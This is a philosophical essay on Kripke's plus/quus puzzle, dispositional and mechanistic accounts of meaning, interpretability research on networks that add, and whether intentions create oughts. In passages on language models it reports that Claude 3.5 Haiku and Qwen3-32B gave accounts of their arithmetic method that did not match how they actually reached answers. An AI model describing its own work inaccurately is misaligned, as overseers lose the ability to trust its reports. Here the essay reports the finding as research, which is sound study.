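Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, argues that purely dispositional accounts leave out understanding. She adapts Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings him a slab. In her version, the builder also points to stones under a tarpaulin, and the assistant lifts it and says "Slab" if there is a slab underneath. If the assistant does all this under hypnosis, his saying "Slab" still indicates that a slab is there, much as smoke indicates fire. But he doesn't seem to mean anything by it.

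Ginsborg doubts that a disposition to correct himself would make the assistant mean something by his words. He might, for example, look again at a block he had called a slab and say "Sorry, I meant block". If his original responses didn't amount to meaning anything, it is hard to see how adding another response of the same kind would help.

On Ginsborg's view, a person means something by an expression if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate. A child who continues the series 2, 4, 6 by saying "8" may feel that this is what she ought to say, given the numbers so far, even if she couldn't state a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of normativity primitive, because taking a response to be appropriate doesn't depend on first grasping a rule that makes it correct. If it did, the sceptic could reinterpret that rule as he reinterpreted "count".

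This "ought" is much weaker than it may sound. Ginsborg agrees with those who deny that meaning gives anyone a reason to use a word, even one that other considerations easily outweigh. She also distinguishes appropriate use from true use. In her view, there must be ways people ought to use a noise before it can mean anything, and it must mean something before it can be true or false.

Ginsborg's account is better suited to normativity than to the other two problems, at least if she is right that Kripke was concerned with going on as one ought to. An account that mentions only what Jones would say leaves this out, but on Ginsborg's account, Jones's sense that she is going on appropriately is part of what it is for her to mean something.

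Ginsborg's account requires a disposition to use symbols in some regular way as well as a sense of appropriateness. A sense of appropriateness alone might make it too easy to mean something. Blackburn describes a lunatic who believes he is doing sums when he is only covering pages with symbols, and his conviction that he is following a rule doesn't make it true. If he has no such disposition, Ginsborg's account can exclude him.

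Ginsborg's proposal doesn't solve the finitude problem. Jones finds her answers appropriate for the sums she can do, but those answers fit both addition and skaddition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a pattern of responses people *ought* to give seems to be consistent with more than one interpretation, just as a pattern of actual responses is. Ginsborg could let Jones's dispositions decide between addition and skaddition, but she would then need something like Warren's composite dispositions, and would face the same objections.

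The error problem remains too. The man who forgets to carry is as comfortable writing 28 as Jones is saying 125, and the shopper feels no unease when he picks up the margarine. If we counted only what they would still find appropriate after seeing the marbles or reading the label, we would be relying on self-correction again, and we would have to say whose corrections count and when.

Ginsborg also gives up part of the dispositionalists' hope of explaining meaning in purely descriptive terms, because she takes the notion of appropriateness as basic. She assumes less than someone who takes the state of meaning addition as basic, a move Kripke called desperate, since one could take a response to be appropriate whether adding numbers or fetching slabs. But taking an answer to be appropriate is already a state of mind with a particular content. The sceptic can ask what makes it that state, and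 not merely a feeling of ease that comes with familiar answers.

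## Can the inner workings of a machine settle it?

A system's dispositions come from something inside it. If the dispositions don't fix an aim, perhaps the mechanism that produces them does. Machines are a good test of this idea because engineers can open them up and trace every part. When a calculator has a component that carries the one, it seems obvious that the calculator is adding.

Kripke thought this was less obvious than it seems. He sketched his reasons in a long footnote to his 1982 book and developed them in a lecture in Austria in August 1984, which the Kripke Center's *Archive* lists as "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata". In the lecture, Kripke was speaking for himself, not for Wittgenstein. Burgess (2016) sets out the argument in *Kripke on Functionalism*, working from a transcript.

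### The machine that fell from the sky

Kripke was arguing against *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by the part it plays in a larger system, whatever the system is made of. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam compared minds to computer programs. A mechanical adder carries the one by turning a gear, and an electronic adder carries it by sending a pulse. Putnam thought two physically different creatures could share a mental state in much the same way.

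One answer to what makes a machine multiply is that it gives the product of any two numbers. But real computers have limited storage, so Kripke compared them to *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length if it reads them column by column from the right, because it only has to store whether it is carrying a one. It can't multiply numbers of any length this way. To multiply 1,000 by 1,000, it would have to write two more zeros and then a 1 after reading all the digits of both numbers. Longer numbers can require more zeros, and eventually a machine with a fixed number of states can't keep track of how many to write.

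We could instead say that the machine is running a program that would multiply any two numbers if it had unlimited storage. But every physical device that runs such a program sometimes slips and eventually breaks down, so its outputs fit many functions besides multiplication. Burgess calls one of these *nultiplication*:

x nult y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N

x nult y = 0, otherwise

He wants N to be so large that nobody will ever meet a case where the two functions differ, so he sets it at a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. This N is too small, because it could have as few as a hundred digits, and encryption software routinely multiplies longer numbers. A number with more digits than there are particles would serve his purpose.

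Kripke argues that we can't settle whether a device multiplies by asking whether it would give the product whenever it didn't malfunction. Burgess regards this as the most crucial point in the lecture. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what things are supposed to do. From physics we can learn only whether a device is malfunctioning *as a multiplier* or *as a nultiplier*. A device that printed 0 when given two enormous numbers would be malfunctioning as a multiplier and working perfectly as a nultiplier, and we would still need to know which program to judge it by.

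Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the resulting circle, in which we can't tell which function a machine computes until we set aside its breakdowns, but can't identify the breakdowns until we know which function it computes. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), Buechner warns that unless someone solves this problem, we may never know exactly what computers are.

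That seems excessive for the computers we own, because we can usually ask someone what they are for. Kripke's argument applies to a machine that, as he puts it, just fell from the sky, with no designer we could ask. Burgess thinks our brains are in the same position unless a god designed them and has told us what he intended.

*Computational Implementation* (2016) points out that a computer scientist uses a model of a computation mainly as a blueprint, whereas a psychologist uses one as a hypothesis about what is going on in a creature's mind. We want the model to match the system in both cases, but we correct a mismatch by repairing the device in the first case and by revising the hypothesis in the second. The blueprint is like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, and the hypothesis is like the detective's record. With a machine that fell from the sky, we have only a hypothesis and no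 blueprint.

### What the parts rule out

Kripke's argument is easy to confuse with a more extreme one. Putnam, who had by then given up functionalism, argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program, because we can always pair the states the object goes through with the steps of the program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that running a program takes much more than such a pairing. As Schweizer explains in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Chalmers's account requires that each state cause the next in the way the program specifies, and that the object would have gone through the right states given different inputs, conditions that a rock does not meet.

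The same conditions exclude most of the sceptic's rival functions. A machine that quadds has to do something different when either number reaches 57, so it needs a part that detects this. If we open an ordinary adding machine and find no such part, and nothing else that does the same job, it isn't running a program for quaddition. The mechanism can even help exclude skaddition, which fitted everything Jones was disposed to say. An adding machine treats every column alike, and it has no part that would switch the answer to 5 when the numbers get long enough.

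The sceptic could reply that the machine is a skaddition machine with the switch missing. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, makes the general point that a machine with a stuck gear is working correctly relative to some eccentric program, and that a gear that doesn't stick is faulty relative to that program. But if a machine can count as running a program while lacking the parts the program calls for, then every machine is running every program badly. That is as implausible as saying that a falling rock is trying to fly. It is reasonable to require that the machine contain much of the program's structure.

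It is harder to say how much. Schweizer gives the example of a pocket calculator that accepts numbers of up to six digits and so can't add a million to a million. He thinks whether it is running an addition program is a matter of degree, and where we draw the line depends on what we want from the calculator. Even so, what it does may be closer to addition than to anything else we can think of, which would be enough to answer the sceptic about quaddition.

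Schweizer has a better objection, about symbols. Suppose a device outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. If 1 stands for "true", the device computes "or". If 0 stands for "true", the same device computes "and". Reinterpreting the symbols does not change what causes what in the device, or what would cause what in circumstances that never arise. So a complete account of the mechanism includes how the symbols affect one another, but not what they stand for.

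Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that a very minor addition to the standard account of computing is enough to escape Kripke's circle. One could try describing a machine's working conditions physically, such as by a range of temperatures and voltages, without mentioning what it is supposed to compute. This would deal with an adding machine that overheats, but not with one that gets sums wrong at every temperature.

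Suppose that a machine adds the digits in each column but has no wire to carry a one to the next column. Given 27 and 15, it prints 32, like the child who never learned to carry. It might be an adding machine that left the factory with a wire missing, or a cipher machine that is working correctly, since one traditional way to encipher a message is to turn it into digits and add a secret key without carrying. The two machines could be physically identical. An engineer who took them apart would learn exactly which function both of them compute, and would rule out quaddition and countless other functions, but she would not learn that one of them was broken.

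On a mechanistic account of computation, such as the one Gualtiero Piccinini defended in *Physical Computation* (2015), one of the two machines can count as broken. On such an account, a computer is a mechanism that is for processing its inputs according to a rule, which is its function. But if the two machines are for different things, the difference has to come from outside them, perhaps from the people who made or used them, so the inner workings can't determine the aim on their own.

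### A mind has more parts

The cipher machine has very little inside it. A person who is adding, like the man putting out chairs for his guests, also has beliefs, desires and expectations that bear on the answer. Many functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects within a network like this, instead of by a program. David Lewis, who worked out this view in the most detail, based the network on common knowledge about the mind, such as that injuries typically cause pain and that pain typically causes a desire to be rid of it.

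Kripke believed that his argument also applied to this kind of functionalism. Burgess, who is otherwise sympathetic, can't see how it would. The argument depends on a gap between an ideal program and an imperfect device, but Lewis's theory involves no ideal program. It describes only what typically causes what, so it already allows for exceptions.

Burgess's doubt seems right about malfunction, but the finitude problem is harder to solve. To explain what it is to intend addition, Lewis's theory would have to describe causes and effects that an intention to skadd lacks. But the two intentions would typically lead people to say, do and be surprised by the same things, because they differ only over numbers that nobody can reach.

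Burgess also describes the answer to this from Lewis and his followers, who hold that some distinctions are more natural than others, regardless of human interests. Burgess compares these distinctions to the planes along which a crystal tends to split. A jeweller's light tap doesn't trace the whole plane, but it makes the crystal split there. Similarly, what Jones says and does may not single out addition on its own, but addition is the most natural function close to what she says and does, so that is what she means. On Lewis's view, naturalness is part of what makes it true that she means addition. This differs from the claim that addition is a simpler hypothesis, which Kripke dismissed as a point about evidence.

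Burgess finds this hard to believe, and there is also a more specific worry. Addition is presumably more natural than addition without carrying, which depends on writing numbers in base ten. That would explain how the child could be trying to add. But it would equally imply that the cipher machine is trying to add, when it is adding without carrying, just as its makers wanted.

### Opening up a network that adds

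A neural network acquires its procedures in training, as an automatic process adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings to improve the network's outputs. Engineers don't write these procedures, so the network, like the machine that fell from the sky, comes with no blueprint of them. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what a network is doing by examining its insides, and addition has been one of their test cases.

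Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks that had learned modular addition, which is like arithmetic on a clock. If the modulus is 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 is 37. The researchers found that the networks turn each number into an angle and combine the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

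cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

Here ω sets how far around the circle each step goes. For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. It does this for several values of ω, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by disabling parts of the calculation and checking how the answers changed.

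This shows that the trained network isn't just looking up memorized answers. It also avoids the finitude problem, because with a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 possible questions, and anyone can check them all. But other procedures would also work. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions research on networks with a different design, which do modular addition without the trigonometric identities. So finding out which procedure a network uses is different from finding out that it adds.

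The middle of training is the most interesting stage for this question. In a similar experiment, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on about 3,830 of the 12,769 questions and tested them on the other 8,939. Networks trained like this first memorize the training questions and do badly on the rest. Then, often much later, they start getting the rest right, which researchers call *grokking*. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts that do the general calculation appear before the test results suddenly improve. Until then, "noise" from the memorized answers drowns out their effect.

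Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the half-trained network couldn't add numbers it hadn't seen, but looking inside would reveal a partly built adder and something interfering with it. This is the best evidence that inner workings can separate a performance error from success at some other task, and it doesn't depend on what the network would output after correction.

But the memorized answers are only "noise" if the network is supposed to add. If the researchers had wanted a network that reproduced the 3,830 training answers and gave arbitrary answers to everything else, memorization would have been correct and the growing adder would have been the fault. The researchers know which part to call noise because they chose the task.

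### A model that misdescribes its method

Language models learn arithmetic from text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and reports two paths working in parallel. One path roughly estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

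When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the calculations.

The finding is evidence that the model neither memorized the answer to this sum nor used the school method. It also shows that we can't rely on a system's own account of its procedure. The model's case is worse in one way than that of Jones, who said she adds by counting, because the model's description is false even if we interpret every word normally.

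The model may still have been adding. A shopkeeper who totals a bill by rounding up and subtracting the difference is adding, even if he would describe the school method when asked. The mechanism also doesn't determine what would count as a mistake. If the estimate came out ten too high, the model would answer 105, and we would call this an error because we know that the question was about a sum. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so there may be other paths that nobody has found.

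### Longer numbers than the model has seen

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the problem of plus and quus to language models. A model sees a finite number of sums in training, as Jones did in her childhood. The researchers trained several models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

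| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra information about each number | 20 digits | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
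| Qwen3-0.6B, digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

Llama-3.2-1B got about 94% of its sums right at the lengths it was trained on, and almost none when the numbers were one or two digits longer. The models tested are small and far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so these figures don't show how well language models in general can add.

Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule for addition should add longer numbers correctly too, or at least get worse gradually. They take the sudden collapse to be what we should expect from the plus and quus problem. This isn't quite right, because Kripke's argument implies nothing about accuracy, and the sceptic would ask the same question about a model that got every sum right.

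The collapse raises the question of whether these models were following a different rule or failing to carry out the same one. Someone who can add two-digit numbers in her head may fail with ten-digit numbers because she loses track of the digits, and we don't conclude that she means something else by "plus". The models may have a similar problem. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test a model's ability to represent the numbers as well as its ability to add them, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

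The last row of the table offers some support for this explanation. Marking the digit positions helps a model line up the columns but doesn't supply the rule for carrying, and accuracy on the longest numbers rose from zero to 34.20%. However, the researchers trained that version with the marks. Its success shows that a network of this kind can learn to add somewhat longer numbers, but not that the ordinary version had learned the same rule and was only losing track of the digit positions.

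Barman and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.2-1B with a *probe*, a simple statistical tool for reading a piece of information from a network's internal state. Just before the ordinary version started to answer, the probe identified the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With extra training on the structure of numbers, this rose to 84.8%, but accuracy still collapsed on longer sums. Despite the low figure, the ordinary version usually wrote the correct last digit for sums of familiar lengths. It may have worked out the digit later, or in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

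In another experiment, the researchers gave larger models an explicit procedure for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step. They switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 out of 100 with 35-digit numbers. But only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct steps. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote steps that lead to 100,000 and then gave the right answer, 96,460. As with Claude's account of carrying the 1, the steps it wrote were not how it got the answer.

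In this case we can say exactly what went wrong, because the instructions supplied a procedure to judge the model by. The model found the sum but failed to follow the procedure. The first experiment has no such instructions, only a list of sums that fits many rules.

We can't tell from accuracy scores which rule, if any, the models in that experiment were following. Finding a pattern in their wrong answers would help but wouldn't settle it, because the child who forgets to carry also makes errors in a pattern. Tracing the mechanism would help more. If researchers found a part that adds and carries correctly but receives the wrong digits when numbers are long, it would be natural to say that the model was adding and made a mistake. If they found only a collection of shortcuts that work for numbers of up to 15 digits, nothing inside the model would extend to 16. Its answers to longer sums would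 still be wrong as sums, but we would need a reason from outside the model to call them its mistakes.

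## Does intending to do something mean that one ought to do it?

Kripke thought that a person's dispositions could not supply a standard of correctness, because they only determine what she would do, not what she *should* do. The same could be said of the mechanism inside her. If he is right, choosing better dispositions or examining the mechanism more closely won't supply the standard. If aims involve no oughts, this objection fails, though the finitude and error problems remain.

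On page 37, Kripke says that Jones should answer 125 *if* she intends to accord with what she meant by "+" in the past, but she may not intend to. Boghossian (2003) points out in *The Normativity of Content* that someone who means addition by "+" can still choose to say what she knows is incorrect. A person who lies about a sum still means addition. So what Jones means doesn't settle what she should say unless she also intends to accord with that meaning, and we need to know whether she ought to act on that intention just because she has it.

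### Urges and commitments

One reason to think so is that deciding to do something differs from merely being inclined to do it. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, Bilgrami (2010) argues that the word "desire" is ambiguous in this way. A desire to smoke a cigarette can be an urge, which is a disposition, or a *commitment*, which involves thinking that one ought to smoke it. Someone can have both, but they are separate states. Bilgrami is writing about beliefs and desires, but intentions look even more like commitments. A smoker who has decided to quit intends not to smoke, even though she still has the urge.

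A commitment can survive repeated failures that would cast doubt on an urge or other disposition. If an unprotected glass doesn't break when we strike it hard, we start to doubt that it was fragile. But the smoker may really have decided to quit even if she has a cigarette every day for a month. According to Bilgrami, people can fail often to live up to a commitment, even in suitable conditions, and still have it, as long as they are prepared to accept criticism when they notice the failure and to try to do better. They might do this by cultivating the right dispositions, as the smoker would if she stopped keeping cigarettes in the house.

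This would explain how someone can have an aim without matching dispositions. But being prepared to accept criticism also sounds like a disposition, much like Blackburn's disposition to withdraw an answer after checking it. Bilgrami allows that having a commitment may involve a second-order disposition to try to do better, but he denies that this reduces commitments to dispositions. He defends this denial with what he calls a *pincer* argument.

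The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that nobody could define "good" in natural terms, because we can always sensibly ask whether the things that fit the definition are good. Bilgrami applies this to dispositions in one half of his pincer argument. A person who knows that she is disposed to do something can still ask whether she ought to do it, and her question isn't trivial, unlike the question of whether a bachelor is unmarried. So being committed to something can't be the same *by definition* as being disposed to do it.

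The other arm of Bilgrami's argument addresses philosophers who think that commitments are dispositions as a matter of discovery, not definition, just as water is H₂O. Bilgrami replies that someone could deny this identity without contradiction, so that person's word for the commitment must convey something more than the state it refers to. If it conveys a further natural property, we can ask Moore's question about that property. If it conveys something that isn't natural, the attempt to explain commitments in natural terms has failed.

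But Moore's question is just as open when we ask it about intentions. A man who has decided to poison his business partner can still ask himself, "I intend to kill him, but ought I to?" Unlike the question of whether a bachelor is unmarried, this one isn't settled by the meanings of its words. If the test shows that dispositions aren't oughts, it also shows that intentions aren't.

Bilgrami calls commitments *internal* oughts, so he might say that the poisoner only has to think he ought to kill his partner. But people often intend to do things they think they ought not to do, as when the smoker decides to have one last cigarette and disapproves of herself as she lights it. And if the poisoner does think he ought to kill his partner, he is wrong.

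### Norms that define an attitude

In *Normativism defended*, by contrast, the British philosopher Ralph Wedgwood (2007) holds that norms of correctness and rationality define every concept and every type of mental attitude. On his view, having a concept requires being disposed to meet certain basic requirements of rationality, such as accepting some simple inferences. People who reason badly still have these dispositions, but something prevents the dispositions from showing.

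Chess helps explain the appeal of the idea that norms define intentions. A piece is a bishop because of the rules about how it may move, whatever it looks like, and it is still a bishop when a cheat slides it along a row. If intentions are similar, someone can fail to do what an intention requires and still have it.

Warren had trouble saying which influences on Jones's brain count as interference without assuming what her brain ought to do. Wedgwood can say that interference is whatever stops people from being rational. This avoids the circularity only by giving up on explaining aims in descriptive terms. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, argues against building rationality into content at all. He thinks psychologists should separate a person's competence with a concept from how rationally she performs with it.

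Even if Wedgwood is right about what defines an attitude, it's unclear that anything follows about what one ought to do. The rules of chess define a bishop, but they don't give anyone a reason to start or continue a game. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) argues that nothing genuinely prescriptive follows from any sense in which norms constitute attitudes or their contents. There may be good reasons to believe one thing and not another, but he thinks they come from moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value.

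### Sorting without prescribing

Those who deny that aims are normative can grant that intentions have conditions of fulfilment. A height bar at a fairground separates children who are tall enough for the ride from those who aren't, but this doesn't imply that the shorter children ought to be taller. Similarly, an intention to buy butter may separate purchases that fulfil it from those that don't, without implying that one ought to buy butter.

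Philosophers have mostly debated this question about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) describes a *simple argument*, which starts from the platitude that if "green" means green, it is correct to apply it to green things and incorrect to apply it to others. The argument concludes that people ought to apply it to green things and not to others. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who co-wrote the entry, accept the platitude but reject the conclusion. Dictionaries list both normative and non-normative uses of "correct", and Glüer and Wikforss think the platitude needs only a non-normative use, which just sorts applications of the word into, say, true and false ones. In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), they extend the argument from words to thoughts. Having correctness conditions is essential to a thought, but they don't think this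 makes thoughts normative.

Normativists reply that "correct" is a normative word. On its own, this reply leaves the two sides with different intuitions about a word. But both sides agree on which uses of "green" are correct, so normativists need to show that adding an "ought" to this classification is useful to a theory of meaning.

Anandi Hattiangadi, another leading critic, has argued that it is hard even to state what the ought requires. Suppose that Jones, because she means addition by "+", ought to give the sum of any two numbers. Then she ought to give some sums that are too long to hear in a lifetime, but most philosophers accept that people can only be obliged to do what they can do. We could say instead that she ought to give an answer *only if* it is the sum. But, as Hattiangadi and Krister Bykvist point out, this implies only that she isn't obliged to give a wrong answer, not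 that she is forbidden to give one. Similarly, nobody is obliged to wear a green hat today, but wearing one isn't forbidden.

Daniel Whiting, who defends the normativity of meaning, suggests replacing "ought" with "may", so that Jones may give an answer if and only if it is the sum. This avoids both difficulties, since no one has to do everything she may do.

Hattiangadi also objects that ordinary obligations don't depend on whether someone wants to fulfil them. A person who has promised to feed a neighbour's cat ought to feed it even if she would rather stay in bed. But if neither Jones nor the person she is talking to cares whether what she says is true, it is hard to see what obligation she breaks by giving a silly answer. Whiting thinks she still breaks one, though not a serious one. *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* explains that, on Hattiangadi's view, the only plausible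 oughts here depend on a desire to speak the truth or to communicate. The meaning of "+" can then give Jones a reason to answer one way without being normative, just as rain can give her a reason to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry.

Claudine Verheggen replies that what a word means always bears on how to use it when we want to say something meaningful, whatever else we want, whereas rain bears on what to wear only if we have certain further desires. This may well be a real difference, but what a speaker ought to do still depends on what the speaker wants to do.

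Boghossian, who had defended the normativity of meaning in the 1980s, came to distinguish between attitudes, holding that belief is normative but desire is not. He thinks that nobody understands what it is to believe something without understanding that one ought to believe it only if it is true. By contrast, if Ebenezer wants Al Gore to be the next president, his desire will be satisfied if and only if Gore wins, but Boghossian does not think that this condition involves any ought.

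Intentions are harder to classify than beliefs or desires. Like desires, they are fulfilled when the world comes to match them, but they also set a standard for judging what a person does. If a shopper intends to buy butter but picks up margarine, he has made a mistake by that standard. It isn't obvious, though, that he ought to buy butter just because he intends to.

### The poisoner

The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of what intentions demand in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that intentions are parts of plans, and that people make plans because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another and with their own future selves. *The Varieties of Normativity* gives the example of someone who decides today to visit friends tomorrow. She can still change her mind, but the decision commits her in a way that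 a wish would not, so she can now look up trains without reconsidering whether to go.

Plans are useful in this way only if they fit together. Bratman therefore held that intentions are subject to two demands. The first is *consistency*, which requires that one could carry out all of one's intentions together if one's beliefs are true. Someone can want to spend tonight in Paris and also want to spend it in Rome, but it would be irrational to intend both. The second is *means-end coherence*. If someone intends an end and believes that she won't achieve it unless she now forms an intention to take some necessary step, she should form that intention.

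This second "should" seems to be just what Kripke needs, but having an intention can't mean that one ought to take the necessary means. Suppose the poisoner believes that he can only kill his partner with arsenic, and that he must buy it before the shop shuts at five. His intention would then mean that he ought to buy the arsenic. But before he made up his mind, he had no reason to buy arsenic for this purpose and excellent reasons not to, and he can't have given himself a reason just by deciding to commit murder.

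Bratman called this the problem of *bootstrapping*, because people would create reasons for an action merely by intending it, as if pulling themselves up by their own bootstraps. Even if the intention created only a weak reason, easily outweighed by the reasons against murder, he would still have a reason to buy the arsenic that he didn't have before he decided. A weak reason could also change what someone ought to do. If the reasons against moving house were very slightly stronger than the reasons for it, deciding to move anyway might make moving what she ought to do.

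Decisions often change what people have reason to do. If the woman visiting her friends has bought a ticket and her friends have cooked dinner, her reasons to go come from the ticket and the dinner. If she had decided to go and then changed her mind before doing anything or telling anyone, her earlier decision would give her no reason to get on the train.

### Taking the means or giving up the end

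Many philosophers, notably John Broome, answer the bootstrapping objection by looking at how much of the sentence the word "ought" governs, which they call its *scope*. Write E for "he intends the end", M for "he intends the means" and O for "he ought to make it the case that", and take for granted his belief that the means are necessary. Means-end coherence can then be either of these:

Narrow scope: if E, then O(M)

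Wide scope: O(if E, then M)

On the narrow reading, if the poisoner intends to kill, it follows that he ought to intend to buy the arsenic. On the wide reading, he ought only to avoid intending to kill without intending to buy the arsenic. He can do that either by intending to buy it or by giving up the murder. He would satisfy the requirement even if he gave up the murder and still bought the arsenic for another reason, such as killing rats.

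On the wide-scope reading, a man is incoherent if, at one minute to five, he still intends to kill, still believes that he needs arsenic from this shop, and doesn't intend to buy any. It doesn't follow that he ought to buy it, because he could also become coherent by giving up the murder. He ought to give it up because murder is wrong, but the requirement of coherence doesn't favour either option.

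Accepting this reading concedes a lot to the anti-normativists, however, because it means that an intention never implies that the person ought to do what he intends. At most, he ought either to do it or to stop intending it. If Jones intends to keep to what she meant by "+", it follows only that she ought either to answer 125 or to give up that intention. Alan Millar reached a similar view about words. He thinks that people who use a word with its ordinary meaning join a practice and commit themselves to following its rules, but that they may have reason to leave the practice, so it doesn't follow that they ought to do what the rules require.

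Two further cases raise problems for the wide-scope reading. First, the poisoner could restore coherence by persuading himself, against all the evidence, that his partner will die without arsenic. This wishful thinking would satisfy the requirement, but it hardly seems as good as changing his plans. Second, suppose he is so obsessed with the murder that he can't stop intending it before the shop shuts. The only way left for him to be coherent is to buy the arsenic. If he ought to be coherent, it seems to follow that he ought to buy it, which is the conclusion the wide-scope reading was meant to avoid.

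A defender could reply that "ought" in the requirement only describes what a coherent mind would be like, not what anyone has reason to do. This seems right to me about much of our talk of rationality, but it makes coherence a standard for classifying minds that doesn't prescribe anything to them.

Means-end coherence also doesn't account for the errors that matter most here. The shopper who picks up margarine is coherent, since he intends to buy butter, believes that the tub contains butter and intends to buy that tub. The person who means to press Button A and hits Button B is also coherent. Bratman's demands concern how a person's intentions and beliefs fit with one another, but in a performance error an act doesn't fit an intention. So even if people ought to be coherent, picking up the margarine is a mistake for some other reason. We also can't ask whether the intention to buy arsenic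 fits the intention to kill until something has made them those two intentions, and the sceptic questions whether anything does.

### Is there any reason to be coherent?

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), the American philosopher Niko Kolodny questioned whether people have any reason to meet requirements like these. Suppose that the poisoner hesitates until the shop has closed and goes home without the arsenic. He is incoherent because he still intends to kill his partner, but his partner is alive because he didn't buy it.

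He has a strong reason to give up his plan, which is that it would kill his partner. That reason would be just as strong if he had bought the arsenic and become perfectly coherent. He has no reason to carry out the plan, and it is hard to find any further reason for him to make his intentions fit together. If he won't give up the murder, we should hope that he stays incoherent and doesn't buy the arsenic.

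Harmless plans seem to work the same way. If the shopper intends to buy butter but stays on the sofa until the shops close, he may have had a good reason to get up, but that reason came from whatever made the butter worth having, not from his intention to buy it. If he no longer needs butter, he has no reason to go and can drop the plan.

Kolodny also offered an explanation of why coherence seems to matter. People who intend to do something usually believe they have good reason to do it, and so believe they have good reason to take the means. When we tell someone he ought to take the means, we are pointing out what follows from his own view of his reasons, and that view may be mistaken, as the poisoner's is.

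Bratman's original account suggests one answer, that the general habit of making plans cohere is useful. But following a useful habit can be useless in a particular case, such as the poisoner's. Bratman later argued that people have reason to govern their own lives, and that someone whose intentions conflict isn't doing so. This may give most people some reason to be coherent, but that reason would come from the value of self-government, not from the poisoner's intention to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that rationality is normative as controversial, so that claim is a weak foundation for an argument that was supposed to start from something obvious.

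### What remains of Kripke's argument

On the usual reading, Kripke's normativity argument is *prescriptive*. Its first premise is that meaning addition by "+" implies that one ought to give certain answers, and its second is that having a disposition does not. The conclusion is that meaning addition can't be having a disposition. If the anti-normativists are right, the first premise is false and the argument fails. The wide-scope reply doesn't save the argument, because Jones can satisfy a wide-scope requirement by changing her intention instead of answering 125.

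Other commentators, including Martin Kusch and José Zalabardo, give the argument a *justificatory* reading, on which what Jones means has to be able to justify her answer or guide her to it. The bare fact that she would say 125 can't do either. Kripke complained that on the dispositional account, 125 would be an arbitrary response that pops out of her like a jack-in-the-box.

This reading doesn't need unconditional oughts, but it faces other problems. The encyclopedia entry points out that any fact can guide people who believe it, as facts about the weather do, so normativists have to show that meaning guides people in some special way. Ginsborg worries that the idea that meaning something involves following instructions seems to be a philosophical theory rather than common sense, so Kripke can't fairly use it to rule out a rival theory at the start. The idea also threatens a regress, since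 it is hard to see how anything could instruct Jones what to say unless it already had a meaning. Ginsborg's own primitive ought avoids the anti-normativists' objections because it gives no one a reason to act. But Alexander Miller has objected that a person can't intelligibly take a use of a word to be appropriate unless she already takes the word to have a meaning or a standard of correctness.

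According to Guardo's *Semantic Dispositionalism and Non-Inferential Knowledge* (2014), the usual reading leaves out one of Kripke's remarks. Kripke asked whether he was supposed to justify his answer with a hypothesis about his past dispositions, and whether he records and investigates the past physiology of his brain. These questions would have no role in Kripke's argument if it were only about what one ought to do, but Guardo takes them to be central to it.

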